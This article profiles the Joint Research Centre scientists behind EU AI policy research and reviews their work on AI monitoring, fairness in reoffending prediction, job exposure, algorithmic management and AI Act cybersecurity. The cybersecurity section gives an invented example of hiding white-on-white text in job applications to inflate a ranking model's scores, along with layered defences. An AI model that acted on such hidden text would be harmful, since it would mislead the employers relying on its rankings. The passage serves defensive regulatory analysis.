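# The people behind the Joint Research Centre's work on artificial intelligence

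## How the JRC's AI work began under Annoni and Craglia, 2016 to 2020

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the in-house science service of the European Commission, which proposes European Union laws and oversees how member states apply them. JRC scientists do research for the Commission's policy departments but do not make or enforce law, and their publications carry a notice that the results do not imply a policy position. Since 2018, a fairly small number of them have supplied much of the research behind EU policy on artificial intelligence. The work started under two specialists in geographic data, Alessandro Annoni and Massimo (Max) Craglia, and economists, lawyers and security researchers soon joined.

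Their main partner in the Commission was DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy. It later drafted the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which sets duties according to the risk a system poses. DG CONNECT also houses the AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024 to help implement the Act and to supervise general-purpose AI models. These models can do a wide range of tasks and go into many different products.

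The JRC is a separate department with its own hierarchy. In *Digital transformation in Europe*, Francesca Campolongo lists a headquarters in Brussels and research sites in Geel, Karlsruhe, Ispra, Petten and Seville. Directors run the directorates, which each contain several units. Campolongo, a mathematician, joined in 1998 and rose through this hierarchy. She headed the Finance and Economy Unit, became a deputy director in 2021, as the Joint Research Centre's *Francesca Campolongo* records, and later became director for digital transformation and data.

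Project teams cut across this structure, and the manager responsible for a piece of work usually doesn't do the analysis. A head of unit manages staff and a programme of work, a lead scientist answers for the content of the research and need not be an official, and a project officer does the research. On Digitranscope, a three-year JRC project on how societies govern digital data, the lead scientist was Henk Scholten, an Amsterdam professor who also ran a mapping company. Craglia, a senior expert, coordinated the project, and Marina Micheli, Igor Calzada and Jiri Hradec were project officers (Joint Research Centre, 2021).

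### Two careers in shared geographic data

The fullest public account of Annoni's career is *Alessandro Annoni*, a profile by the International Society for Digital Earth, a scholarly society that promotes digital representations of the planet. Annoni was the society's president from 2019 to 2025. He took a physics degree in Milan, managed companies in remote sensing, mapping technology and software, and joined the JRC in 1997. According to the profile, he spent "several years" in the private sector. An earlier profile by the society gives two decades, which fits better with the roughly forty years of professional experience mentioned in the later one.

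At the JRC, Annoni headed the units for spatial data infrastructure and Digital Earth. Much of their work was for INSPIRE, an EU directive that sets common rules for geographic data so that users can combine, for example, river maps from two neighbouring countries. Annoni's staff supported the design of the directive and coordinated its technical side. In 2016 he became head of the Digital Economy Unit, which studied the economic and social effects of digital technology, and stayed there until he retired in April 2020.

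Craglia worked on the same directive after an academic career. According to the Research Data Alliance's *Max Craglia*, he trained as a civil engineer in Milan, took further degrees at Edinburgh and Sheffield in planning and geographic information systems, and spent 17 years at Sheffield teaching and researching geographic information policy. In 2005 he moved to the JRC in Ispra, where he was responsible for developing the INSPIRE regulation on metadata, the standard descriptions of what a dataset contains. He also studied the effects of such data infrastructures.

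It is less clear when Craglia left the JRC. In early 2021 the centre still listed him as a senior expert in its Digital Economy Unit, working on the effects of AI in different economic sectors, so he stayed at least some months longer than Annoni. His page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists papers with JRC colleagues as late as 2023, but joint papers often appear long after one of the writers has changed jobs. He therefore left some time after January 2021, but public sources don't give a more precise date.

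Annoni and Craglia, whose earlier work was making maps compatible, came to lead AI research partly because AI arrived on the Commission's agenda while Annoni was running the unit for the digital economy. But the subjects also overlap. Machine-learning systems derive their rules from examples, so their accuracy depends on large amounts of consistently described and labelled data. Annoni and Craglia had spent years persuading public bodies in many countries to do this with their map data. They also had practice in getting national governments to agree on common technical terms, which is most of what a European monitoring service has to do. This background seems to explain why the JRC's early AI work stressed shared public data and differences between regions, though economists and lawyers in the same group had their own reasons for caring about access to data.

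### The report of December 2018

Before 2018 the JRC had many AI projects but no common AI programme. It held a first internal workshop on AI in Ispra on 23 May 2018. The proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC* (Anderberg, Asturiol and colleagues), had 72 contributors and described work on customs fraud, floods, migration and crime. One group searched the movement records of shipping containers for suspicious patterns. Another used social media to estimate migration, and detected a rise in the number of Venezuelans in Spain before official statistics covered it. Henrik Junklewitz was looking for leads in digital evidence with algorithms that group unlabelled data. Ignacio Sanchez and two colleagues had combined several imperfect measures of password strength into a better one. Junklewitz and Sanchez later worked on security requirements for the AI Act.

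Craglia's task was to turn expertise of this kind into a single view for policymakers. The result was the Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective*, which he edited and which was published at the start of December 2018. The first of its two parts explains the technology and compares Europe with its rivals, including a chapter on China. The second covers ethics, law, education, the economy, cybersecurity, computing and energy, data, and the ability of societies to absorb shocks.

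The comparison of regions used a census of organisations involved in AI. Official statistics had no category for AI, so Giuditta De Prato and colleagues had devised a way to compile the census from other records. They made a dictionary of AI keywords and searched for them in patents, business registers, scientific publications and research projects. They then matched the organisations they found across the sources and mapped who worked with whom. For 2009 to 2018 they found about 35,000 organisations, of which 16,000 had done some research or innovation and 19,000 were purely industrial.

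| Share of world total, or ratio | USA | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI organisations | 28% | 25% | 23% |
| Organisations active in research | 13% | about 25% | 42% |
| Purely industrial organisations | 41% | about 25% | 7% |
| Firms with venture capital | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| AI organisations per billion euros of GDP | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

Craglia's team concluded that the USA, China and Europe were three leaders of similar size, with the USA strong in companies, China in research institutions, and Europe balanced between the two. China accounted for 57% of the organisations applying for AI patents. Europe accounted for about 30% of papers at the top AI conferences, just behind the USA at 33%.

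The census counts organisations regardless of size, so Google counts the same as a firm of five people, although the same chapter puts the 2017 research spending of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at 13.9 billion dollars. The research records were all in English, which the Joint Research Centre acknowledged may have understated China's share. Britain supplied a quarter of the EU's organisations, a little over 6% of the world total. Without Britain, which left the EU in January 2020, the EU's share on the same data would have been about 19%, clearly behind China's.

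The summary, which most officials would have read, also misreports parts of the chapter. It describes patent applicants as patents and conference papers as papers in top journals. The claim that China had six times as many research organisations as industrial ones apparently comes from dividing 42% by 7%, which are percentages of different totals. The underlying counts give a ratio of about five. For the USA, they give almost four industrial organisations to each research one, where the summary has three. These errors don't change the ranking, but they suggest that the picture of three equal powers was partly a result of how the team counted.

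Part two is more cautious. The economists reviewed forecasts of the share of occupations at risk of automation, which ranged from 9% to almost 50%. They judged the high ones alarmist because they counted the tasks machines would take over but not the new tasks and extra demand that could follow. They thought the evidence on employment and growth was inconclusive, but expected income inequality to widen. On security, the report describes how an attacker can corrupt the data a system learns from, or craft an input that fools a trained system, and warns that training a system to resist such attacks usually reduces its performance somewhat. It also cites an expert consensus at the time that "general AI" was several decades away, which helps explain why it hardly mentions the general-purpose models that later took up so much of the JRC's attention.

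The recommendations followed Craglia's interests fairly closely. Public administrations should learn from internet companies and build platforms where they, local firms and citizens pool well-labelled data. Each region should do this around a Digital Innovation Hub, a centre where small businesses and public bodies can get technical help and test new tools. Europe should invest in computing near the sensors and phones that collect data, as well as in large data centres. Scientists needed better ways to evaluate algorithms and explain their decisions. The ethics chapter took up two rights proposed in earlier European work: the right to human contact, such as a human carer instead of a robot, and the right to refuse profiling or tracking.

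In the 2018 legal chapter, the team treated strict EU data protection as an asset and asked whether liability rules could cope with systems that learn. They observed that softer schemes are often preferable to binding law but left the choice open, and the chapter contained no early draft of the AI Act.

The Joint Research Centre's launch notice, *Launch of Flagship report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), used much stronger language than the report. It placed a European "AI for society" between "AI for profit" and "AI for control", and warned that with the wrong choices European values "may be confined to the dustbin of history". The report had said that winning or losing a race was not really the question for the EU.

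The chapters have no bylines, so who worked on what has to be inferred from the references. De Prato's link to the census is explicit. The China chapter draws on a study that Claudio Feijóo of the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid did for the JRC, and the education chapter refers readers to a report by Ilkka Tuomi, the other outsider among the twenty main contributors. Passages on how people interact with machines and on computer-generated singing cite Emilia Gómez, who led HUMAINT, the JRC team on human behaviour and machine intelligence. The pages on digital labour platforms cite Enrique Fernández-Macías. Songül Tolan, whose later work dealt with fairness and jobs, is also named as a contributor. Junklewitz and Sanchez are the most likely writers on cybersecurity, judging by what they had presented in May.

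The Joint Research Centre's official record confirms the list of twenty. It includes most of the people who matter to the JRC's later AI work: Annoni, Craglia, Stefano Nativi, Gómez, Tolan, Fernández-Macías, Sanchez and Junklewitz. The main person missing is Josep Soler Garrido, who worked on technical standards for the AI Act.

In the Digitranscope team's brochure, the Joint Research Centre stated that the Coordinated Plan on AI, which the Commission and the member states agreed in the same month as the report, had adopted the report's recommendations on local data, training and social inclusion. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the report came out on 3 or 4 December and the plan on 7 December. Drafts may well have circulated inside the Commission beforehand, but the report lists shared data spaces and networks of innovation hubs among the priorities already under discussion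 for the plan, so influence could have run in either direction, or both. The brochure also stated that the team passed its findings on data governance directly to the officials preparing a law on that subject. This is more believable, though it too comes from the people who did the work.

### AI Watch and Nativi's work on standards

The more lasting product of December 2018 was a monitoring service, AI Watch. *AI Watch* (Annoni, 2019), a set of slides for a conference in Ispra, traces the service's mandate to two documents. In its AI strategy of April 2018, the Commission promised to follow AI developments systematically and build an index of them. The Coordinated Plan then named AI Watch as the service to help governments agree on common indicators. The European Commission describes DG CONNECT and the JRC as joint coordinators of AI Watch. Within the JRC, it belonged to Annoni's unit.

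It had eight tasks for 2019 to 2021. Seven were to track the organisations active in AI, investment, progress in the technology, uptake by different industries, Europe's share of the robotics market, national policies, and the use of AI in public services. The eighth was to create an index combining such measures. The list in Craglia's report a year earlier had not included investment.

Annoni openly acknowledged the obstacles. There was no agreed definition of AI, and choosing one was politically sensitive. No official statistics suited the purpose, and a proper survey might be three years away. Rival observatories were publishing about 400 reports a year, and much of what circulated about jobs was anecdotal. These obstacles are a reason to treat the firm percentages of 2018 with caution. AI Watch took over the same kind of census and the same problem, since the measured size of the AI sector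 depends on which keywords are counted.

In *AI Watch*, Van Roy compared the national AI strategies that the Coordinated Plan had encouraged member states to finish by the end of 2019. Martinez-Plumed and Duch Brown helped write the first annual activity report. Annoni retired about sixteen months after the launch, and AI Watch continued until 2022. According to the European Commission's *AI Watch*, the project's interactive dashboards contain no data newer than 2020. They therefore cover European AI only before chatbots became a mass product.

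Stefano Nativi linked this monitoring to technical standards. He had led a unit at Italy's National Research Council for more than ten years and taught at Padua, Florence and Jena, according to the International Society for Digital Earth's *Stefano Nativi*. His field, like Annoni's, was information technology for the earth sciences, and both men won the European Geosciences Union's Ian McHarg Medal, Annoni in 2013 and Nativi in 2019. At the JRC he became lead scientist for big data. He edited the proceedings of the May 2018 workshop, which led to a network of JRC staff working on AI and big data, and he coordinated that network.

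Nativi was also the JRC's contact point with JTC 1, the international committee on information technology standards, and with SC 42, its subcommittee for AI. Such committees settle terms and test methods that companies in many countries use. A contact point passes information back and forth but does not decide what a standard contains, so the title alone is not evidence that he shaped one. He had a more active role at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, where the Group on Earth Observations' *Stefano Nativi* lists him as co-chair of a group on the environmental efficiency of AI. In *AI Watch*, he also presented the monitoring service to a European project on standards. Standards became much more important to the JRC once the AI Act let companies use them to show compliance.

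### The JRC's own account of its role

The JRC's own short history of these years, *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (April 2026), divides EU policy on AI into three phases. In "exploration", roughly 2018 to 2020, scientists supplied a vocabulary for AI and its risks, and AI Watch compared national strategies. In "transition", 2021 to 2023, they helped policymakers define terms such as "AI system" and "general-purpose AI", worked on requirements for high-risk systems, and gave advice during the negotiations on the AI Act. "Maturation" began in 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, and the work turned to technical standards and helping public administrations use AI.

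Almost everything Annoni directed falls in the exploration phase. He retired two months after the Commission's White Paper of February 2020 opened the consultation on a law.

The account is good evidence of what JRC staff worked on and when, as its sequence of phases matches the dates of the laws and plans, but it is weak evidence of how far their work influenced policy. The JRC was describing itself, on the anniversary of a Commission policy, when it called scientific research the "backbone" of the EU's work on AI. The account names no scientist, and it identifies no clause of the AI Act that changed because of a JRC finding and no advice that lawmakers rejected.

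## Research on fairness and jobs by Gómez, Tolan and Fernández-Macías, 2018 to 2022

Much of the JRC's early research on how algorithms affect people's lives and jobs came from its site in Seville. Emilia Gómez ran HUMAINT there after a career in music technology. She worked with Songül Tolan, an economist, and Enrique Fernández-Macías, who studies work and employment. All three had contributed to the 2018 report that Craglia edited. Their later studies were narrower, and they published the data and code for the two main ones, which makes those easier for outsiders to check.

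### From music research to HUMAINT

Gómez trained as an electrical engineer and earned a doctorate in computer science. Her field was music information research, which uses computers to analyse recordings so that people can search and compare them. She studied how people describe music and built computer models of it, according to *Emilia Gómez*, a profile by ELLIS Alicante, a Spanish research institute that she advises. She co-founded the company BMAT and became the first woman to lead the International Society for Music Information Retrieval.

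Gómez was an associate professor at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, where she led the music information research lab. She took leave from her professorship to join the JRC but kept running the lab, according to her biography in Underline's *Emilia Goméz*. Music research has to compare what a program detects in a recording with what people hear in it, and the HUMAINT team made similar comparisons between programs and people in its research on decisions and work.

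HUMAINT began as a temporary project in the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies, which also housed Digitranscope. The centre brings in postdoctoral researchers, and sometimes an outside lead scientist, for subjects where the JRC wants more expertise. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT* announced a three-year project on how machine learning might affect human behaviour and welfare. Another notice from the university, *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC*, lists a comparison of human and machine intelligence among the aims, along with the need for evaluation and regulation. The launch workshop took place on 5 and 6 March 2018. UnBias' *European Commission initiatives to explore regulatory requirements for AI* (2018) is a short note by workshop participants from a British project on algorithmic bias.

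The centre could move successful projects into the regular work programme, as it did in 2019 with CEPAM, one of its first five, according to the Joint Research Centre's brochure. HUMAINT took longer. The OECD's speaker page *Emilia Gomez Gutiérrez*, apparently from 2021, still places it in the centre, around the time its three years would have run out. By March 2026, the European Commission's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)* described it as an established JRC team. The exact date of the change is not on public record. It probably happened because Gómez's team had become useful to other departments, since she was scientific coordinator of AI Watch and her team gave technical advice on the proposed AI Act.

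Tolan came to the JRC from labour economics, after working in the public economics department of DIW Berlin, a German research institute. In November 2017, DIW Berlin announced that Tolan had defended a dissertation on partial retirement and financial aid for students (*Songül Tolan has successfully defended her dissertation*). The publications listed in EconPapers' *Details about Songuel Tolan* then turn abruptly to algorithms and AI. In 2018 Tolan published a JRC review of fairness in algorithmic decisions and, with Bertin Martens, another on AI's effects on employment, incomes and growth. Tolan therefore moved to Seville in late 2017 or in 2018.

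Fernández-Macías took a doctorate in economic sociology at Salamanca and taught there before spending several years at Eurofound, the EU agency in Dublin that studies working conditions. In a biography on a personal website, Fernández-Macías mentions working at Eurofound on the European Working Conditions Survey, which collects details of what people do in their jobs. Fernández-Macías's *Articles in Peer-Reviewed Journals* lists both Eurofound and JRC reports in 2018, so the move to the JRC was probably that year. At the JRC, Fernández-Macías coordinates a small team on employment and skills.

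### Predicting reoffending in Catalonia

In *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (2019), Tolan, Miron, Gómez and Carlos Castillo compared machine learning with a professional assessment as ways to predict which young offenders would reoffend. Castillo was one of several academics at Universitat Pompeu Fabra who collaborated with HUMAINT.

They used records of all 4,753 people who finished a sentence in Catalonia's juvenile justice system in 2010, for crimes committed between the ages of 12 and 17. The records show who had reoffended by the end of 2015. Only 855 of them had gone through the professional assessment, so the comparison covers that smaller group, which had a higher average risk of violence.

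The assessment was SAVRY, short for Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth. A professional rates 24 risk factors as low, moderate or high, and notes whether six protective factors are present. History of violence, for example, is rated low for no earlier acts, moderate for one or two, and high for three or more. The professional then judges the overall risk, and this rating need not follow the total.

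Tolan and colleagues trained seven kinds of algorithm, each time holding back a tenth of the people to test the predictions. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Method | Information used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
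| SAVRY total | 24 risk factors | 0.64 |
| Expert's overall rating | SAVRY and professional judgement | 0.66 |
| Best machine learning | SAVRY items and expert's rating | 0.66 |
| Best machine learning | Demographics and criminal history | 0.70 |
| Best machine learning | Both sets | 0.71 |

The gain is modest, and nearly all of it comes from the extra information. With only the SAVRY material, the best algorithms did no better than the experts. The comparison also slightly disadvantaged SAVRY, because the study counted all rearrests and SAVRY was designed to predict violence.

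To check fairness, the team compared women with men, and foreigners with Spanish nationals, using three ratios:

- **Demographic disparity** is the share of a group that a method classes as high risk, divided by the same share in the reference group.
- **False positive disparity** compares how often the method wrongly classes people as high risk when they do not go on to reoffend.
- **False negative disparity** compares how often it classes people as low risk who do reoffend.

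A ratio of 1 means the two groups fare equally. Tolan and colleagues treated ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 as acceptable, a convention from US law that has no legal force in Catalonia.

Among people who did not reoffend, the algorithms wrongly classed foreigners as high risk almost twice as often as Spaniards. They also missed a smaller share of the foreigners who did reoffend than of the Spaniards. The errors favoured women, whom the algorithms wrongly flagged less often than men. When trained on demographic data, the algorithms also more often missed women who reoffended. The SAVRY total mostly stayed within the limits on both counts, so Tolan and colleagues called SAVRY fair "in general". Their results for smaller groups weaken this conclusion somewhat, because both the SAVRY total and the experts wrongly flagged people from the Maghreb, in north-west Africa, more often than Spaniards.

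Much of the problem comes from differences in recorded reoffending rates, which were 46% for foreigners and 32% for Spaniards, and 40% for men and 20% for women. If a method flagged 60% of those who will reoffend and 30% of those who won't in both national groups (invented percentages), it would flag about 44% of the foreigners and 40% of the Spaniards. Equal error rates would therefore still produce unequal shares labelled high risk. Of the people flagged, 63% of the foreigners but only 48% of the Spaniards would reoffend. Adjusting the method to equalise one of these measures would make another unequal. The recorded rates may also be biased, because they count rearrests and police may watch some groups more closely.

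In 2020 the researchers published a follow-up that tested two possible causes of the gaps: the groups' unequal reoffending rates and the use of information closely linked to sex or nationality. One remedy added examples to the training data until both groups had the same reoffending rate. The other used an existing technique to transform the data so that it hid each person's group, along with indirect clues to it. Both remedies usually narrowed the gaps, which suggests that both causes matter, but neither worked reliably.

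The sample included only 108 women, so adding copies of their records also magnified chance patterns, and some corrected models ended up biased against women. Equalising rates for foreigners as a whole still left people from the Maghreb at a disadvantage, while one model came to favour Latin Americans. The gap narrowed partly because the algorithms made more mistakes about Spaniards, so some of the improvement was doubtful. Balancing the rates lowered AUC by about 0.01, and hiding group membership lowered it by about 0.06, which is most of the advantage over SAVRY.

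Deleting nationality from the data does not solve the problem either. Algorithms that used only SAVRY material, which does not include nationality, still disadvantaged people from the Maghreb.

The follow-up also showed that the uncorrected algorithms relied mainly on sex, nationality, age, province and criminal record. This is arguably a stronger objection than any of the ratios, because professionals use SAVRY to plan treatment, and a young person can stop taking drugs but can't change a birthplace or a past conviction.

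The researchers knew of no such algorithm in use for young offenders. They pointed out that one would meet both tests for a high-risk application in the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, and argued for human oversight. Their work therefore dealt with a question in the debate that led to the AI Act, though this doesn't show that anyone drafting the law relied on it.

### Measuring how AI research relates to jobs

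The next large project drew more directly on Tolan's background in labour economics. In it, HUMAINT's computer scientists worked with Fernández-Macías, who contributed his knowledge of job surveys. In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) ranked occupations by how closely they relate to current AI research. They called this relationship "exposure" and did not equate it with job losses.

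The difficulty is that AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare systems, rarely resemble work. Hardly anyone plays Go for a living, but a program that plays it well needs memory and planning, which many jobs also need. The team therefore used 14 cognitive abilities to connect jobs and benchmarks. The method has five steps:

1. **Describe the jobs.** The team combined two international surveys of workers with O*NET, a US database of occupations, and scored the intensity of 59 tasks in 119 occupations from 0 to 1.
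2. **Link tasks to abilities.** Six researchers marked the abilities that each task absolutely requires, discussed the results and marked them again. A link counted if at least two of them made it. Writing e-mails, for instance, requires comprehension and communication.
3. **Build an ability profile for each job.** The team multiplied task intensities by these links and averaged over related tasks, so that well-documented kinds of work did not count extra. They then rescaled the ability scores to add up to 1 in each occupation.
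4. **Measure research on each ability.** AI specialists linked 328 benchmarks to the same abilities. The team estimated activity on each benchmark from how often it appeared in AI Topics, an archive of papers, news and blog posts.
5. **Combine the two.** For each ability, the team multiplied its share of the job by the intensity of research on it. The sum of these products is the job's exposure score.

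The rescaling in step 3 lowers the score of jobs that need many abilities at once. Tolan and colleagues compare a surgeon with a person who screens offensive images online. Both depend on vision, but the surgeon has to combine it with skilled movement, so progress in computer vision alone should affect the surgeon less.

In this example with invented numbers, two jobs involve the same two tasks. Writing reports needs comprehension and communication, and moving goods needs sensorimotor interaction (perceiving and handling objects). An office worker has an intensity of 0.8 for writing and 0.4 for moving goods. The three ability scores are therefore 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and dividing them by their total of 2 gives the profile in the table. A warehouse worker has intensities of 0.2 and 0.6, so the three scores already total 1.

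| Invented numbers | Comprehension | Communication | Sensorimotor interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker's profile | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Warehouse worker's profile | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| AI research intensity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Office worker's exposure | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Warehouse worker's exposure | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The office worker is more exposed. But suppose researchers turn to robotics and the intensities become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The office worker's score falls to 0.30 and the warehouse worker's rises to 0.40, even if no robot has improved and no warehouse has bought one.

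In the results, based on research data for 2018, office clerks, doctors and teachers had higher exposure scores than cleaners, waiters and shop assistants. Better-paid occupations were generally more exposed. Most of the exposure came through abilities for handling ideas, such as comprehension, attention and search, and conceptualisation. Computer vision was heavily researched but added little exposure because few of the listed tasks seemed to require vision. Tolan and colleagues acknowledged that their list lacked some tasks involving navigation and visual information, so the method may understate the exposure of physical jobs.

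They also compared their ranking with three earlier ones that relied on US job data. The correlations were positive but all below 0.5, so the four methods rank many occupations differently. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues published a short version of the study, *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (2022), with the same research data and findings.

The method's main limit is that it measures research activity, not what AI systems can do or whether employers find it worthwhile to use them. Tolan and colleagues chose this measure because scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and they accepted that heavy research sometimes produces no progress.

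The broad ranking has held up fairly well. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) found in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* that more than a third of white-collar workers used AI tools at work, compared with 6% of workers in elementary occupations such as cleaning.

The explanation behind the ranking has held up less well. In 2021 the team found almost no research on social interaction or on metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge. They concluded that AI was unlikely to affect abilities for dealing with people in the near future, and that workers who combined these abilities with analytical skills might earn more. By 2026, general-purpose models could hold long conversations, write software and carry out extended tasks. The team had mentioned large language models as something to watch, but their method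 counted activity one benchmark at a time, which is poorly suited to a single model that does well on hundreds.

The evidence on jobs is less settled. In *Enrique Fernández-Macías*, Fernández-Macías summarizes recent research and answers the question of whether robots destroy jobs with "not in Europe, at least so far". But that research is mostly about industrial robots, and in the 2021 ranking, office and professional jobs are the most exposed. The newer survey figures on AI use don't settle the question either, because they cannot include people whom employers decided not to hire.

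### Monitoring and management by software

Fernández-Macías has argued that the debate about job losses distracts from a larger change in how employers organise and supervise work. This research began with platform workers, such as drivers and couriers who get their jobs through an app, and the first JRC report on them appeared in 2018. It then moved to ordinary workplaces that had adopted similar methods. The JRC's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* lists two 2022 publications by Fernández-Macías and Baiocco, one with two other colleagues, on what algorithmic management is and how it differs between settings.

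Digital monitoring means collecting data about workers electronically, for example when they enter a building. Algorithmic management means using software to assign tasks, set hours or evaluate performance. Fernández-Macías and colleagues use "platformisation" to mean the spread of both practices and of the digital tools that make them possible.

After a trial survey in Germany and Spain in 2022 and 2023, the Joint Research Centre and the Commission's employment department ran a much larger one, AIM-WORK. It is the latest survey with Fernández-Macías as an author. In late 2024 and early 2025, the polling company Ipsos called random mobile numbers in all 27 member states and interviewed 70,316 people. The sample represents the working-age population of each country.

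Over 90% of workers used digital devices, and 30% had used AI tools for work at least once in the previous twelve months, mostly chatbots for writing and translation. The European Commission rounded the 30% up in the headline of its announcement, *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025). Most users thought AI had made their work easier. Employers digitally monitored the working hours of 37% of workers and the arrival and departure of 36%. Software automatically allocated working time for 24%.

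The last figure is higher than others for Europe. In Eurofound's 2024 survey, reported in *A new world of work*, only 10% of workers said that a computer programme determined, to a large or some extent, when they worked. Differences in wording probably explain part of the gap, since workers may think that an automatic shift rota allocates their hours but doesn't decide them. The measured share of workers under algorithmic management therefore depends a good deal on how the question is worded, and the differences between kinds of work are more informative than the totals.

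Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues sorted workers by the combination of practices they faced. About 2% were under every form of monitoring and algorithmic management. Another 7% had "physical" platformisation, in which employers track where workers are and software directs what they do, mostly in mining, transport and logistics. A further 9% had "informational" platformisation, in which software tracks their activity and evaluates their performance, most often in finance and insurance. 33% used digital tools but were under neither monitoring nor algorithmic management, and 6% used no digital tools.

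Workers under the full or physical forms reported more stress and less autonomy and flexibility. The informational form had no significant link with worse conditions, which is perhaps surprising, because monitoring office work can be intrusive. Workers answered the survey only once, so it can't establish that the software caused the stress. Warehouse and transport jobs may have been stressful before, and employers may introduce such systems where they already supervise closely. Two JRC colleagues, Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani, have since used the same data without Fernández-Macías in *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe* (2026).

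## Security and technical standards for the AI Act: Sanchez, Junklewitz and Soler Garrido, 2021 to 2026

The research on fairness and jobs was useful background for the AI Act, but engineers couldn't learn from it how to build a system that complies. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 required high-risk AI systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to be accurate, robust and secure, but it didn't specify how to test for this. At the JRC, Ignacio Sanchez, Henrik Junklewitz, Ronan Hamon and Josep Soler Garrido worked most on that question.

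### The scientists and their co-authors in DG CONNECT

Sanchez, who also appears in records as Jose Ignacio Sanchez Martin, was working on password strength in 2018, and Junklewitz on digital evidence. Both later studied attacks on AI systems, as did Hamon. Soler Garrido concentrated on technical standards.

Their official publications give few details of their training, posts or units, so their exact roles are partly inferred here. Junklewitz was first author of the main security report, and Hamon was first author of a later journal article. Sanchez is listed last on both, where research groups often put their senior member, and so probably supervised the security work. Soler Garrido was first author of two papers on standards and the contact person for the second.

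Officials from DG CONNECT co-wrote the security report and both standards papers. Tatjana Evas and Antoine-Alexandre André worked on all three, Salvatore Scalzo on the first standards paper and Thierry Boulangé on the second. This gave the JRC a much more direct way to influence policy than publishing a study and hoping officials would read it. Officials could ask the scientists whether a requirement was technically feasible, and the scientists could ask what it was supposed to mean.

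The papers explain the law from inside the institution that proposed it, so they are not independent assessments of it. Their shared author lists also don't show who contributed which idea, or whether any clause of the law changed as a result.

### The 2023 report on cybersecurity

The JRC's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) came out on 11 September 2023, while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law. Junklewitz and colleagues analysed Article 15 of the proposal, which contains the cybersecurity requirement, and drew four guiding principles from it:

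1. The duty applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to its parts. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, whereas a system may also include databases, sensors, a user interface and filters on what goes in and out.
2. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, has to carry out a security risk assessment. It examines the design, identifies the risks and chooses measures to reduce them.
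3. Security needs an integrated and continuous approach. Providers should combine proven practices, such as controlling who has access, with controls specific to AI, such as checking training data for tampering.
4. The known techniques for securing models have limits. A system can still comply if other measures reduce its risks effectively, but for some high-risk systems that use emerging technologies, compliance may not be feasible.

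The first principle matters because nobody knows how to make a complex model resist every input an attacker might design. If the law applied to the model alone, many useful systems could never comply.

Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applications, and some applicants discover that white text on a white background, which a recruiter can't see, raises their score. In a test with 100 doctored applications (the numbers are invented), the trick works in 40. The provider then changes the system to convert each application into an image and read the visible text from it, which stops 35 of the 40. A recruiter who checks the highest-ranked applications catches another three. Only two of the 100 attacks now succeed, although the model itself is as vulnerable as before.

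That result covers only the attack in the test. Applicants who learn about the conversion step will try something else, so the assessment has to continue after the product goes on sale.

The fourth principle is the most striking because it came from Commission staff, who were acknowledging that some systems might have no lawful way onto the European market, whatever their makers did. This seems most likely where the model has to act immediately on material from strangers, because no person has time to check the output and a filter may be as easy to fool as the model.

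In 2024 the four JRC scientists returned to the subject without DG CONNECT co-authors. *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations* (Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues, 2024) connected the security problem to conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a product meets legal requirements.

### The legal criticism of Article 15

Lawyers found the final text of Article 15 hard to apply. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) pointed out that the Act regulates systems, while most technical research on attacks deals with models. A company could therefore wonder whether a well-defended model is enough to comply.

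The JRC's reading largely answers this, because it allows that a well-defended model may not be enough and that a weak one may be acceptable. Nolte and colleagues cite the JRC report on what a system contains. But because the final article mentions measures for training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model itself, they conclude that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. Junklewitz and colleagues, working from the proposal, had written that the requirement does not apply directly to components. Any competent risk assessment would examine the parts anyway, but the difference could matter to a company whose system passes as a whole although one component fails.

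The required level of protection is also unclear. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity, but systems must be "as resilient as possible" against accidental faults and only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the duty is stricter for accidents because providers have more control over them. They also note that the Act allows some remaining risk. This fits the JRC's second principle, in which the risk assessment, rather than a set threshold, determines how much protection a system needs.

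Article 15 mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity, although other EU laws also require organisational measures. The JRC's third principle covers practices and procedures as well as technology. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, also provides criteria for judging both technical and organisational solutions. Covering both is sensible engineering, but neither a scientific report nor a standard can add a duty that the law leaves out.

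Other objections to the Act remain unresolved. It lists "model flaws" among the weaknesses to address, a term with no settled meaning in machine learning. It requires consistent performance throughout a system's "lifecycle" but defines neither term. It also treats cybersecurity as protection against deliberate attacks, while the EU's Cybersecurity Act also covers accidents.

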